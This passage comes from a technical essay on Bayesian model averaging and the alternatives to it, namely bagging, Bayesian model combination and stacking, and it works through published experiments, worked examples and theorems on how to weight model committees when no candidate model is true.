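Machine-learning researchers ran into these extreme weights in the late 1990s, when they compared BMA with simpler ways of building a committee. The main one was bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. It fits one learning method to many random resamples of the training data and gives each resulting model an equal vote. Each resample is as large as the original dataset but contains only about 63 per cent of the original examples, because some are repeated. The votes don't depend on how well each model fits, yet bagging often makes fewer errors than a single model.

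*Bayesian Model Averaging in Rule Induction* (Domingos, 1997) tested BMA on four tasks. In two, which involved combining rules or sets of rules learned from data, BMA was less accurate than ad hoc methods. In the other two, including a search for currency trading rules, BMA averaged over every possible rule but usually gave the same answer as the single best-fitting rule. BMA's weights were very unequal even when the models' accuracies were close, and often only one model had any influence.

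### Is bagging a Bayesian average?

In the same year, Domingos's *Why Does Bagging Work?* tested whether bagging succeeds because it approximates BMA. If so, he reasoned, replacing the equal votes with posterior weights should improve it. He compared the two on 26 standard datasets, using decision trees, which classify a case through a series of tests. Every version of the weights he tried did worse than equal votes on a large majority of the datasets; one version did worse on 19 of the 26. Committees of 10, 25, 50 and 100 models gave similar results.

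Domingos found evidence against a Bayesian explanation for the success of equal votes. In that explanation, equal votes imply an unusual model prior that favours models with more training errors and so cancels the likelihood. This prior would make sense if the models that fitted the training data best were the most overfitted, and so did worst on new data. But when Domingos compared each model's errors on its own resample with its errors on the examples left out, the two were positively correlated in 22 of the 26 datasets. A prior favouring errors should therefore have made the predictions worse.

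Domingos preferred another explanation, that bagging replaces the learner's usual model with a more complex one. Most tree learners are biased toward simple models, and a vote among many trees can draw boundaries that no simple tree would. To test this, he generated many random examples, labelled them with the bagged committee's predictions and trained a single set of rules on them. This rule set was 2 to 6 times as complex as the one learned directly from the data. It was also more accurate on 18 of the 22 datasets where bagging had helped, and achieved about 60 per cent of bagging's reduction in error. Domingos concluded that bagging shifts the implicit prior over models away from simplicity.

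The experiments show that posterior weights are a poor choice for bagged trees, but give weaker evidence about why bagging works. Bagged models are random draws, and if the draws already favour probable models, they should get equal votes. In the three-coin problem, we can bag by resampling the eight tosses many times and choosing the best-fitting coin each time. The 0.8 coin gets 68 per cent of the votes and the fair coin 32 per cent, close to their posterior weights of 73 and 27 per cent. With equal votes, the forecast probability of heads is 0.702, against 0.717 for BMA. Weighting the votes by the posterior as well gives 0.755, which is further from the BMA forecast. The complexity test has a similar weakness, because a Bayesian average of many trees would also be more complex than a single tree.

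### The 17-to-1 weights

Domingos (2000), in *Bayesian Averaging of Classifiers and the Overfitting Problem*, then compared the methods and found that BMA had consistently higher error rates than bagging or partitioning, another simple method. Monteith, Carroll and colleagues (2011), in *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination*, list his results for 26 datasets. Average accuracy was 78.7 per cent for bagging, 76.9 per cent for a single model and 76.6 per cent for BMA. Bagging beat BMA on 19 datasets, lost on five and tied on two. The single model beat BMA on 15 and lost on 11, which is close to an even split.

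Domingos blamed overfitting, meaning that BMA trusted accidental patterns in the training data. The weights came from a simple model of noise, in which one classifier is right about every case but each recorded label has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. A classifier $h$ that agrees with $s$ of the $n$ labels then has posterior weight

$$p(h\mid y)\;\propto\;p(h)\,(1-\varepsilon)^{s}\,\varepsilon^{\,n-s}.$$

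Monteith and colleagues illustrate the problem with two classifiers and 100 examples, estimating $\varepsilon$ from each classifier's own error rate. The likelihoods are

$$0.95^{95}\times0.05^{5}=2.39\times10^{-9}\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.94^{94}\times0.06^{6}=1.39\times10^{-10}.$$

With 100 examples, Bayesian averaging gives a classifier with 95 per cent accuracy 17 times the weight of one with 94 per cent, although they differ by only one correct answer. In a committee with one such classifier and nine that score 94 per cent, the best has about 66 per cent of the weight and outvotes the other nine combined. With 1,000 examples and the same accuracies, the ratio between the two weights is about two trillion.

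Chance typically moves a classifier's measured accuracy by about two percentage points on 100 examples, so a one-point lead is weak evidence of which classifier is better on new cases. The comparison also uses the training data, which favours members that have fitted its noise. But weights of 17 to 1 would be right if one of the two classifiers were the true rule and every disagreement with the labels were an independent random error. Whether such extreme weights are a mistake depends on that assumption.

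### Minka's three circles

In *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (2002), Thomas Minka found Domingos's results unsurprising and said that the only flaw in BMA was "the belief that it is an algorithm for model combination". He described BMA as soft model selection, because it assumes that exactly one model produced all the data and averages only when there are too few data to tell which one.

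His example has three overlapping circles on a plane. A point belongs to class "o" if it is inside at least two of the circles, and to class "x" otherwise. The three candidate models are the circles, each labeling the points inside it "o" and the rest "x". An equal vote is always right because it is the true rule. BMA instead moves its weight to the top circle, which fits slightly better because the circles are not placed quite symmetrically. BMA's accuracy on test data falls as the training set grows.

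Suppose the top circle mislabels 10 per cent of points, the other two mislabel 12 per cent each, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. Each mistake divides a circle's weight by nine. While all three have made the same number of mistakes, they have equal votes and the committee is always right. Once the top circle has made one mistake fewer than each of the others, it has 9/11 of the weight and outvotes them both, so the committee repeats all its mistakes. After 100 examples, the top circle will on average have made two fewer mistakes than each of the others.

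Minka adds that BMA would eventually put all the weight on the better model even if the error rates were 20 and 19.99 per cent. If the two models make their mistakes on different examples, it takes about 40 million examples for the better model's expected lead to match the noise. Long before that, chance gives one model or the other nearly all the weight, as it did with the fair coin.

The loss from choosing one member can be very large. *Bayesian Ensembling* (2025) states that BMA's predictions can be arbitrarily poor compared with those from other weights. Suppose a coin is fair, one model gives heads a probability of 0.99, and another gives tails 0.99. An equal mix has an average log loss of 0.69 per toss, the best possible, while either model alone has a loss of 2.31. The loss from using one model grows without limit as the two models become more confident.

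Minka's example shows that BMA can lose to an equal vote without contradicting the theorem that BMA predicts best, because the theorem assumes that one member is the true source. Papers such as *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023) cite this point as background. The example doesn't show what happened in Domingos's experiments, and Minka says only that this kind of mismatch "may be to blame". He also doubted that benchmark collections are a good way to analyse an algorithm, since they show how it copes with varied data but not how well it uses its own assumptions.

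His account also doesn't explain why BMA did slightly worse than a single model, since soft selection should end up near the best member. A likely reason is that each bagged member is trained on only 63 per cent of the examples, so a committee that gives one member nearly all the weight will tend to predict worse than a single model trained on all the examples.

Minka's remedy was to apply Bayes' rule to weighted combinations of the models instead of to the models themselves. In the circle problem, the posterior would then concentrate on the combination that gives each model an equal vote.

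### Averages that resist overfitting

Domingos's diagnosis might suggest that weighting models by their fit always invites overfitting. Freund, Mansour and Schapire (2001), in *Why Averaging Classifiers Can Protect Against Overfitting*, and in a fuller version, *Generalization Bounds for Averaged Classifiers* (2004), showed that it need not. They assume only that the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which need not match any of the candidate rules. Each rule $h$ gets the weight

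$$w(h)=e^{-\beta\,\hat e(h)},$$

where $\hat e(h)$ is its share of errors on the $m$ training examples and $\beta$ controls how strongly errors count. For a new case, the algorithm compares the total weight of the rules that say "yes" with the total for "no". It takes the logarithm of their ratio, divides it by $\beta$ and abstains if the result is close to zero.

Averaging makes the predictions stable. Replacing one training example changes each rule's error rate by at most $1/m$, so it changes the scaled log ratio by at most $2/m$, however many rules there are. If a forecaster uses only the best-fitting rule, one example can change which rule is best and reverse many predictions at once.

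From this, Freund and colleagues prove that when the algorithm does answer, its error rate is at most about twice that of the best rule, plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. The number of rules appears in their limit on how often the algorithm abstains but not in this limit on errors, so a list with too many rules produces more abstentions instead of more confident mistakes.

The factor of two is unavoidable. Suppose every rule is right on the same 90 per cent of cases, and each is wrong slightly more than half the time on the other 10 per cent. Each rule then has an error rate of about 5 per cent, but the vote is wrong on nearly all the hard cases, so its error rate is about 10 per cent. Averaging can also do much better than the best rule. If one rule errs on an eighth of cases and a great many others each err on a quarter, with three quarters of those others right about every case,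 the average with a small $\beta$ is right every time.

These weights look like BMA's, but they are much flatter. In BMA, the logarithm of the weight ratio between two classifiers grows in proportion to $m$, whereas Freund and colleagues let $\beta$ grow no faster than $\sqrt m$. The table compares the classifiers with 95 and 94 per cent accuracy, for a list of 1,000 rules and the largest $\beta$ allowed by the formula that Freund and colleagues recommend.

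| Training examples | Weight ratio under BMA | Weight ratio under Freund and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 2 trillion | 17 |
| 10,000 | about 10<sup>124</sup> | 8,000 |

The flatter weights amount to BMA with a learning rate of about 0.3 for 100 examples and 0.03 for 10,000. The theorem therefore supports averaging weighted by fit, but not BMA's own weights, and it doesn't directly cover bagging. It is also hard to apply, because the algorithm needs the error rate of every rule on the list.

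### Later tests

Monteith and colleagues repeated the comparison with committees of ten bagged decision trees, on Domingos's 26 datasets and 24 more. They were mainly testing a version of Minka's remedy, but they also reported results for ordinary BMA. The order was the same as before, with an average accuracy of 82.8 per cent for bagging, 82.4 for a single tree and 81.6 for BMA.

The averages exaggerate the difference between the two committees. Bagging was more accurate on 23 datasets and BMA on nine, and they tied on 18. Two datasets, about yeast proteins and contraceptive choice, account for 70 per cent of the total gap. Without them, bagging's average lead falls from 1.15 points to 0.36.

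On the yeast data, bagging scored 60.0 per cent and BMA scored 31.2, the same as always guessing the most common class. This suggests a numerical failure. The likelihood is a product of more than 1,300 probabilities, and on a hard problem like this one it can be too small for a computer to store. If every member's likelihood rounds to zero, the weights can't be calculated. *Bayesian Ensembling* warns of a related fault, in which rounding makes the weights collapse onto the wrong model and never recover. Working with logarithms avoids the problem.

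Davidson and Fan (2006) reported the opposite result in *When Efficient Model Averaging Out-Performs Boosting and Bagging*. They argued from Minka's distinction that averaging should win when the data leave real doubt about which model is best. They created such doubt by flipping 20 per cent of the training labels, by removing part of the training data in a biased way, and by choosing problems with many classes. With flipped labels on a dataset about wine, their two averaging methods had error rates of 26 and 27 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for bagging, although they used 30 trees and bagging used 100. But neither method calculates posterior weights. One grows trees with randomly chosen questions, the other trains trees on simulated datasets, and both average the results equally. The experiment therefore shows that some equally weighted ensembles do better than others, but it doesn't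 support BMA's weights.

Le and Clarke (2022), in *Model Averaging Is Asymptotically Better Than Model Selection For Prediction*, prove that under certain conditions, given enough data, the point forecasts of BMA, bagging, stacking and three other methods do at least as well as those of any member. Minka's circles are consistent with this kind of guarantee, since a committee that has settled on the best circle does exactly as well as that circle. The theorem compares each committee with its members and doesn't rank the committees.

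In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested BMA on models that a language model wrote from a description of each problem. The tasks were to predict yearly losses from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires in US counties, with 20 counties for training and ten for testing. Even with so few observations, BMA gave one model at least 0.998 of the weight in every task. Stacking, with a penalty for departing from BMA's weights, divided the weight among two or three models.

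| Task | Largest weight under BMA | Largest weight under stacking | BMA's test log score | Stacking's test log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes | 1.000 | 0.759 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland floods | 1.000 | 0.588 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfires | 0.998 | 0.666 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

The scores are almost the same, so concentrating the weight did no visible harm here, though ten test counties are too few to reveal a small difference. The flood result also suggests that the models were too similar. Stacking moved 41 per cent of the weight to a second model and the score stayed the same to three decimal places, which would be very unlikely unless the two models made nearly identical forecasts. The circles, by contrast, gained from a vote because they made their mistakes in different places.

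## How should a committee be weighted when no member is right?

Minka's remedy for the circles example applies Bayes' rule to weighted committees instead of single models. Another method, stacking, replaces posterior probabilities with the weights that make the committee best predict data held out from fitting.

### A prior on combinations

Take $K$ models without unknown parameters, and let $q_k(y_i)$ be the probability that model $k$ gives to observation $i$. BMA gives the whole dataset the probability

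$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(M_k)\prod_{i=1}^{n}q_k(y_i),$$

which assumes that one model produced every observation. A committee with fixed weights $w_1,\dots,w_K$ gives it the probability

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,q_k(y_i),$$

which lets each observation come from a different model. An analyst who puts a prior on the weights can use this product as the likelihood, update the prior by Bayes' rule and average the forecasts over all the weightings.

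This solves the problem of the fair coin with two wrong models, which give heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. If the 0.6 model has weight $w$, the committee gives heads a probability of $0.4+0.2w$. A flat prior on $w$ is therefore a flat prior on the chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, which includes the true value at $w=0.5$. After 1,000 tosses, the posterior for the chance of heads has a standard deviation of about 0.016, and the forecast loses about 0.0005 per toss, compared with 0.018 for BMA.

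Monteith and colleagues applied the idea to ten bagged decision trees. They gave each tree a weight of 1, 2 or 3, which makes 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 possible weightings, and rescaled each set of weights to sum to one. Every weighting had the same prior probability. They calculated each weighting's posterior probability from its training errors, using the same noise formula that BMA uses for single classifiers. They then averaged the predictions of all the committees, weighted by these posterior probabilities.

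The formula still strongly favours weightings that are even slightly more accurate, but the winner is now a committee. With three circles, the same scheme has 27 weightings. In 15 of them no circle can outvote the other two, so the committee follows the majority and is always right. In three, one circle decides alone, and in the other nine the vote is tied whenever the heaviest circle disagrees with both others. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the top circle mislabels 10 per cent of points, then after 100 examples a committee that follows this circle alone has made about ten mistakes and the majority none. Each majority weighting is then 9<sup>10</sup>, or about 3.5 billion, times as probable as the weighting that follows the top circle.

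The table gives the average accuracy over the 50 datasets. Boosting trains its members in sequence, concentrates on examples that earlier members got wrong, and gives more accurate members more votes.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| BMA | 81.6% |
| Single tree | 82.4% |
| Bagging | 82.8% |
| Boosting | 83.6% |
| Bayesian average over weightings | 83.9% |

The average over weightings did better than bagging on 32 datasets, worse on 13, and tied on five. In a test on the methods' ranks, its advantage was significant over BMA and the single tree, but not over bagging or boosting. Two datasets, about cars and contact lenses, supply nearly half of its average lead over bagging, and the second has only 24 examples. Its lead over BMA could come from learning good weights, from the prior, or from both. The prior limits raw weights to between 1 and 3, so no tree can have more than a quarter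 of the vote, which prevents the collapse onto one tree that hurts BMA. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

Monteith and colleagues also drew weightings at random in batches of three, and after each batch they shifted the distribution they were drawing from towards the most probable weighting in that batch. This version barely passed the significance test against bagging. They weighted every draw by its posterior probability, although the draws already favoured probable weightings, so the method partly counts the data twice.

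A more thorough Bayesian approach is to learn the members' parameters and the weights together by fitting a mixture model. Yao and colleagues tried this on three regressions, each of which used one of the three predictors that mattered. The mixture model took about 30 times as long as fitting the regressions separately and weighting them by stacking. For samples of up to 50 observations, its forecasts were also worse than stacking's, because it had too many quantities to learn at once from so few data.

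### Scoring each model on data it has not seen

David Wolpert introduced stacking in 1992 as a way of combining point predictions. Yao and colleagues extended it to whole predictive distributions. It has three steps:

1. For each observation, fit every model to all the other observations and record the probability it then gives to the one left out.
2. Choose the weights that give the committee the highest total log score on these left-out observations.
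3. Fit every model to all the data, and average the forecasts with those weights.

If $y_{-i}$ stands for the data without observation $i$, the second step solves

$$\max_{w}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_k),\qquad w_k\ge0,\quad\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k=1.$$

The logarithm applies to the committee's forecast, so a model earns weight by improving that forecast and not by forecasting well alone.

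We return to the fair-coin and bent-coin models, after six heads in eight tosses. The table shows the probability each model gives to a toss, with the bent coin's flat prior updated on either the other seven tosses or all eight.

| | Fair coin | Bent coin, toss left out | Bent coin, toss included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the six heads | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.7 |
| Each of the two tails | 0.5 | 0.222 | 0.3 |
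| Total log score | −5.55 | −5.44 | −4.55 |

When each toss is forecast from the others, the bent coin leads by only 0.10, and the best weights are 0.6 for the bent coin and 0.4 for the fair one. With these weights, the committee's forecast of heads is 0.62, compared with 0.60 under BMA with equal priors. If the forecast of each toss also used that toss, the bent coin would lead by 1.00 and get all the weight.

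### Avoiding the refits

The first step is expensive. Eight models and 3,020 observations, the numbers in one of Yao and colleagues' examples, would need 24,160 fits. But removing an observation from a posterior only means dividing out its likelihood, so $p(\theta\mid y_{-i})$ is proportional to $p(\theta\mid y)/p(y_i\mid\theta)$. It follows that

$$\frac{1}{p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M)}=\int\frac{1}{p(y_i\mid\theta,M)}\;p(\theta\mid y,M)\,d\theta.$$

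The analyst fits each model once, averages the reciprocal of the observation's likelihood over the posterior, and inverts the result. For the bent coin, the posterior average of $1/\theta$ is 1.5, which gives 0.667 for a head. The average of $1/(1-\theta)$ is 4.5, which gives 0.222 for a tail. Both probabilities match the table.

In practice the analyst averages over random draws from the posterior, and a few extreme draws can dominate the average. A draw with $\theta=0.99$ contributes 100 to the average for a tail, where a typical draw contributes 3 or 4. Aki Vehtari, Andrew Gelman and Jonah Gabry recommended Pareto-smoothed importance sampling to address this. It fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest 20 per cent of the reciprocals and replaces them with values from the fitted curve. If the curve's shape parameter exceeds 0.7 for some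 observation, the result may be unreliable, and the analyst should refit the model without that observation.

### Stacking the normal models

In the example with eight normal models and a true mean of 3.4, mixing the mean-3 and mean-4 models cut the KL divergence from 0.08 to 0.011. The best weights are about 0.62 and 0.38, but stacking has to estimate them from the data. With only the two leading models in the committee, estimating the weights from $n$ observations adds about $1/(2n)$ to the expected loss per forecast. The total is about 0.016 with 100 observations and 0.012 with 400, compared with 0.084 and 0.081 for BMA. In Yao and colleagues' simulations with all eight models, stacking had a better log score than BMA at every sample size except the smallest.

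The mixture of the two models can't reach zero because it is too wide. Its variance is about 1.24, while the true distribution's is 1.

The original form of stacking, which minimizes the squared error of the committee's average prediction, does badly here. Any weights that give the committee an average of 3.4 do equally well on this measure, including 0.66 on the mean-1 model and 0.34 on the mean-8 model. That committee has the right average, but its probability density near 3.4 is about 24 times lower than the good mixture's. Yao and colleagues therefore prefer the log score, which takes the whole distribution into account.

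Duplicate models don't hurt stacking, because the copies can share one model's weight in any proportions without changing the forecast. The extra copies of the mean-4 model that worsened BMA's forecasts left stacking's unchanged, apart from small numerical fluctuations.

### Why a poor model can earn a weight

In a comment printed with Yao and colleagues' paper, Marco Ferreira considers a model that forecasts better than its rival 95 per cent of the time but does very badly on the remaining outliers. Suppose model A gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.5 on 95 days in 100 and 0.001 on the other five, while model B always gives it 0.1. Model A's average log score is −1.00 and model B's is −2.30, so BMA soon gives model A nearly all the weight. Stacking gives model A a weight of 0.95 and model B a weight of 0.05, which raises the average log score to −0.95. Ferreira suggests using such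 disagreements between the two methods to find out what the leading model is missing.

The weight of 0.95 is no accident. Yao reports that when the models' forecasts are clearly separated, a model's stacking weight is approximately the share of cases in which it forecasts best. The same work gives a lower limit on stacking's gain over the best single model:

$$\text{gain}\;\ge\;L\,(1-\rho)(1-\epsilon)-\ln K.$$

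Here $\rho$ is the largest share of cases in which any one model is best, and $\epsilon$ is the share in which the best model leads by less than $L$ in log score. For a fair coin and two models that give heads 0.99 and 0.01, $L$ is 4.60, $\rho$ is 0.5 and $\epsilon$ is zero. The limit is 1.60, and the actual gain is 1.61. For models A and B the limit is negative, so it doesn't help decide whether to average.

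Yao and colleagues used stacking to combine eight models that predicted whether households in Bangladesh would switch to a safe well, using data on 3,020 households whose own wells contained too much arsenic. Stacking gave most of the weight to a model with flexible curves for distance and arsenic level, but also gave 0.09 to a simple logistic regression that the flexible model contains as a special case. The flexible model's distance curve fluctuated implausibly at very short distances, and averaging in the simple model flattened it a little. The most complicated model received very little weight.

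### Bayesian weights from leave-one-out scores

A method that needs less computation keeps BMA's formula but replaces each marginal likelihood with the product of the model's leave-one-out probabilities. Seymour Geisser and William Eddy proposed this product in 1979, and Yao and colleagues call the method pseudo-BMA. Like other leave-one-out scores, the product depends little on the parameter priors. In the coin example, pseudo-BMA gives the bent coin a weight of 0.53.

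But pseudo-BMA still scores each model separately and exponentiates the total. For models without unknown parameters it is identical to BMA with an equal model prior, so it collapses in the same way. Yao and colleagues therefore add a resampling step, which repeatedly assigns random weights to the observations, recalculates the model weights each time and averages them. This version, pseudo-BMA+, resembles the bagged posteriors of Huggins and Miller and keeps the model weights further from 0 and 1.

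In the open simulation, where each of 15 regressions used one of the 15 predictors, stacking had the best log score at nearly every sample size. Pseudo-BMA+ always beat plain pseudo-BMA, which did about as well as BMA. Yao and colleagues recommend stacking, with pseudo-BMA+ as a substitute when computing time is short.

### When one candidate is true

BMA should perform best when the true model is on the list, and Clarke (2003) measured its advantage in *Comparing Bayes Model Averaging and Stacking*. His list has three regressions, which use predictors 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. Each simulated dataset has 100 observations, with noise, predictors and coefficients of similar size. Clarke varied which predictors affected the outcome and measured each committee's risk, the expected squared error of its coefficients.

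| Predictors that matter | BMA | Stacking | Most probable model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (on the list) | 0.03 | 0.043 | 0.03 |
| 1, 2, 4, 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 1, 2, 4, 10 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| 1, 2, 10, 11 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

BMA's risk is nearly the same in the last three rows. In each, the closest candidate is the first regression, which lacks two of the four predictors that matter. Stacking does better where another candidate includes a predictor the first one lacks, such as predictor 4. In the last row no candidate includes either missing predictor, so giving weight to the other regressions only adds noise. Clarke reads this row as a case where the missing terms act like extra noise, which BMA handles well.

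BMA leads by 0.013 in the first row, and stacking leads by 0.11 and 0.18 in the second and third. In further examples, Clarke found that stacking usually did better when the true model lay between the candidates or included a term unlike any in the candidates, while BMA did better when the missing term resembled terms in the candidates. He concludes that stacking is more robust in the most important settings, but he limits this conclusion to problems where the main quantities vary by similar amounts and the predictors are uncorrelated.

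Stacking may also be slow to settle on a true model. Grünwald and de Heide (2018), in *Invited discussion to the paper "Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions"*, suspect that it behaves like the Akaike information criterion, which adds a fixed penalty for each parameter. With nested models, that criterion can keep selecting a model that is too large, no matter how much data there is.

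### Where stacking fails

Stacking can't do better than the best mixture of the candidate models, which may itself be poor. In another comment on Yao and colleagues' paper, Merlise Clyde moves the true mean in the normal example from 3.4 to 42. Stacking then does no better than BMA, because the best either can do is put all the weight on the model with mean 8, which is still 34 units away.

Her other example applies to the 15 single-predictor regressions. The predictors' effects add up, but a mixture only averages them. Suppose two uncorrelated predictors each explain 40 per cent of the variation in an outcome and noise causes the rest. One regression alone leaves 60 per cent unexplained. Stacking gives each regression a weight of one half, which halves both effects and leaves 40 per cent unexplained. Adding the two predictions would leave only 20 per cent. With 15 equally important predictors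 that together explain 80 per cent, the best single regression leaves 95 per cent unexplained, the stacked average 90 and the sum 20. So stacking won in that simulation, but all the forecasts it was compared with were poor, and so were its own.

For point predictions the weights need not sum to one, and without that constraint each regression gets a weight of one. Predictive distributions need the constraint, because otherwise the committee's probabilities would not sum to one. Yao and colleagues accept the criticism and advise against stacking long lists of weak models, such as regressions on every subset of the predictors. They prefer one large model with a prior that favours few predictors.

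When there are few observations, leave-one-out scores are noisy, and so are the weights computed from them. In the committee of two normal models, the stacking weight typically varies by about 0.3 from one sample of 15 to the next. Yao and colleagues found the leave-one-out estimates poor when there were fewer than five observations per parameter, so a regression with 20 coefficients needs at least 100 observations. In the nested simulation, where the largest regression was true, stacking was unstable at the smallest sample sizes.

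Grünwald and de Heide argue that the log score itself is part of the problem. They repeated the experiment with easy observations, using polynomials of up to degree 30 and 50 observations, about half of which were exactly at zero. The true curve was flat, but BMA fitted wild curves and stacking fitted milder ones, while a Bayesian regression with a reduced learning rate stayed close to the truth. Stacking caught up with that regression at about 80 observations, and BMA at about 120. The explanation is again hypercompression, which also inflates a large model's scores on left-out observations.

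They accept the method for anyone who cares only about the log score, as Grünwald and van Ommen did for BMA. They also acknowledge that their comparison may be biased. In many runs the software gave senseless results, so they generated new datasets until the diagnostic was satisfactory for every observation.

### Stacking as a Bayesian decision

Stacking doesn't calculate the probability that any model is true, so it may seem to have left Bayesian statistics. In 2013 Clyde and Edwin Iversen argued that it solves a Bayesian decision problem. The analyst has to choose an action, here a forecast $a_w$ that combines the models with weights $w$. Let $\ell(\tilde y,a_w)$ be the loss when $\tilde y$ happens. The rule is to choose the weights with the smallest expected loss, given the data:

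$$\int\ell\big(\tilde y,a_w(y)\big)\,p(\tilde y\mid y)\,d\tilde y\;\approx\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(y_i,a_w(y_{-i})\big).$$

The left side requires a distribution for the next observation that the analyst believes. In the closed setting this is BMA's predictive distribution, and Yao shows that the best weights for the log score are then the posterior weights. Outside the closed setting the analyst doesn't believe that distribution, so Clyde and Iversen replace the left side with the average on the right, which leaves out each past observation in turn and uses it as a stand-in for a future one.

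Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, proved that the difference between the cross-validation error and the posterior expected loss shrinks to zero as the data grow, for squared error, absolute error and log loss. Stacking weights minimize the cross-validation error, so in the long run they also minimize the posterior expected loss. The conditions for the proof include independent observations, models with a fixed number of parameters, and outcomes that are not too prone to extreme values.

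The theorem doesn't strictly cover the open setting. Le and Clarke call a problem open only if nobody can conceive of a true model, so there is no distribution under which the difference could shrink. They consider their result a justification for complete problems, although Clyde and Iversen had used the approximation in an open one with good results. The expectation in the proof is also over the candidates' combined predictive distribution, not the process that produced the data.

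Zulj, Jin and Magnusson (2024), in *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators*, deal with that second limitation. They judge the committee under the true distribution and prove that

$$\frac{L_n(\hat w)}{\min_w L_n(w)}\;\longrightarrow\;1,$$

where $L_n(\hat w)$ is the loss with the stacking weights and the denominator is the loss with the best possible weights. A committee with this property eventually does at least as well as its best member. The proof covers linear regressions with normal priors on the coefficients, including Zellner's g-prior. It allows the outcome to depend on infinitely many influences and the noise to differ between observations. Zulj and colleagues discuss how existing results extend to logistic regression, and in their simulations stacking sometimes beat the best member outright. But the theorem is about point predictions and not the log score,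 and it still assumes that a true distribution exists.

### What stacking assumes about the future

Past observations can stand in for future ones only if the two are similar. Yao and colleagues identify the key assumption as exchangeability, meaning that the order of the observations carries no information. Ordinary stacking also assumes that future cases will have the same mix of inputs as past ones. If half of the patients in a study were over 60 but three quarters of future patients will be, the analyst should count each older patient's score 1.5 times and each younger patient's 0.5 times.

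Which observations to leave out depends on the forecast. To predict results in a new hospital, the analyst should leave out one whole hospital at a time, since leaving out single patients only tests forecasts for hospitals already in the data. For a time series, the analyst can score each observation using only the ones before it, as John Geweke and Gianni Amisano did with economic forecasts. The resulting weights were best on average over the past, so they suit the next forecast only if the models' relative quality is stable. Yao and colleagues suggest letting the weights change over time, with a penalty for abrupt changes.

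Hierarchical stacking, which Yao describes, lets the weights differ between groups of cases. Weights estimated separately would be unstable for groups with few observations, so the method uses a prior that pulls the groups' weights towards each other. The analyst adds the logarithm of this prior to the total leave-one-out score and treats the sum as a log posterior. If the prior allows no differences between groups, the most probable weights are those of ordinary stacking.

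### Models written by a language model

For their disaster-loss forecasts, Bhide and colleagues used Large Language Bayes, a system that averages statistical models written by a language model as short programs, but they replaced its BMA weights with stacking weights. Nobody has reason to expect that any of these programs is the true source of the data, so the setting is open. For each of the three tasks, the researchers had the language model write 250 programs and kept the distinct ones that ran correctly.

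Many such programs contain unobserved quantities that make the leave-one-out probabilities hard to calculate. Bhide and colleagues use a lower bound on each probability instead, which comes from approximating the posterior with a normal distribution. The bound is closer for some models than for others, so a model can lose weight because its posterior has an awkward shape and not because it forecasts badly. The researchers choose the weights by maximizing

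$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,e^{B_{ik}}-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(w^{\mathrm{BMA}},w\big),$$

where $B_{ik}$ is the bound on model $k$'s log score for observation $i$. The last term is a penalty for moving away from BMA's weights, and the researchers set its strength $\lambda$ by testing several values on separate data. It steadies a calculation that would otherwise have to choose among many models using 20 observations.

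The penalty did not always keep the committee close to BMA. In the hurricane task, stacking gave almost no weight to the model that BMA weighted most heavily and split 0.997 of the total between two others. The penalty becomes infinite if that model's weight reaches zero, so it must have been weak compared with the gain in leave-one-out score. Despite that gain, stacking scored slightly worse than BMA on the test counties.

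Bhide and colleagues measure how widely the weight is spread by $1/\sum_k w_k^2$, which is 1 when one model has all the weight and 2 when two models share it equally. It is about 1.0 for BMA in every task, while for stacking it is about 1.6 for hurricanes, 1.9 for floods and 1.8 for wildfires. They think the more even weights better represent the uncertainty about the models, but acknowledge that their experiments don't establish this and that the result depends on how varied the language model's programs are.

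## What does a model's probability mean if every model is false?

Stacking weights can be interpreted simply as the weights that maximise a score. BMA's weights are harder to interpret when every candidate model is wrong, because they start from a model prior, which looks like a degree of belief. A prior of one third on the fair coin seems to mean that the analyst is one-third sure the coin is fair, which an analyst who is certain that every candidate is wrong cannot be.

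Vassend (2018), in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, derives a conflict between the axioms of probability and scientific practice. If the analyst's background knowledge implies that a model is false, the axioms require its prior to be zero. If this holds for every model on the list, no data can raise any model's probability above zero. Yet scientists routinely give such models positive priors. Vassend's examples include formulas for a tropical storm's wind speed that rest on physically impossible idealisations, and family trees of languages that assume one language splits into two in an instant. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, think the problem is general because most statisticians do not believe their models, so their prior belief in the whole set is "not 1 but 0".

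The conflict also arises without averaging. Each parameter value in a single regression is also a hypothesis that the analyst thinks is false, and selecting one model amounts to giving it a weight of one.

### Supposing that the list is complete

Eicher and colleagues defined a model's prior as the probability that it is correct, given that one of the candidates is. On this reading, the 0.8 coin's posterior weight of 0.73 means that if the coin is one of the three kinds, the probability that it is the 0.8 coin is 0.73. An analyst can accept that and still think the coin is none of the three. Vassend credits the philosopher Jan Sprenger with a version in which the analyst openly supposes something false.

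The usual definition of conditional probability divides by the probability of the condition. Here the condition is that one of the listed models is true, which has probability zero, so the analyst has to judge directly what would hold if it were met. Vassend suggests considering the possible world most like ours in which one of the models is true, and asking which model that is. This requires ranking possible worlds by their similarity to ours.

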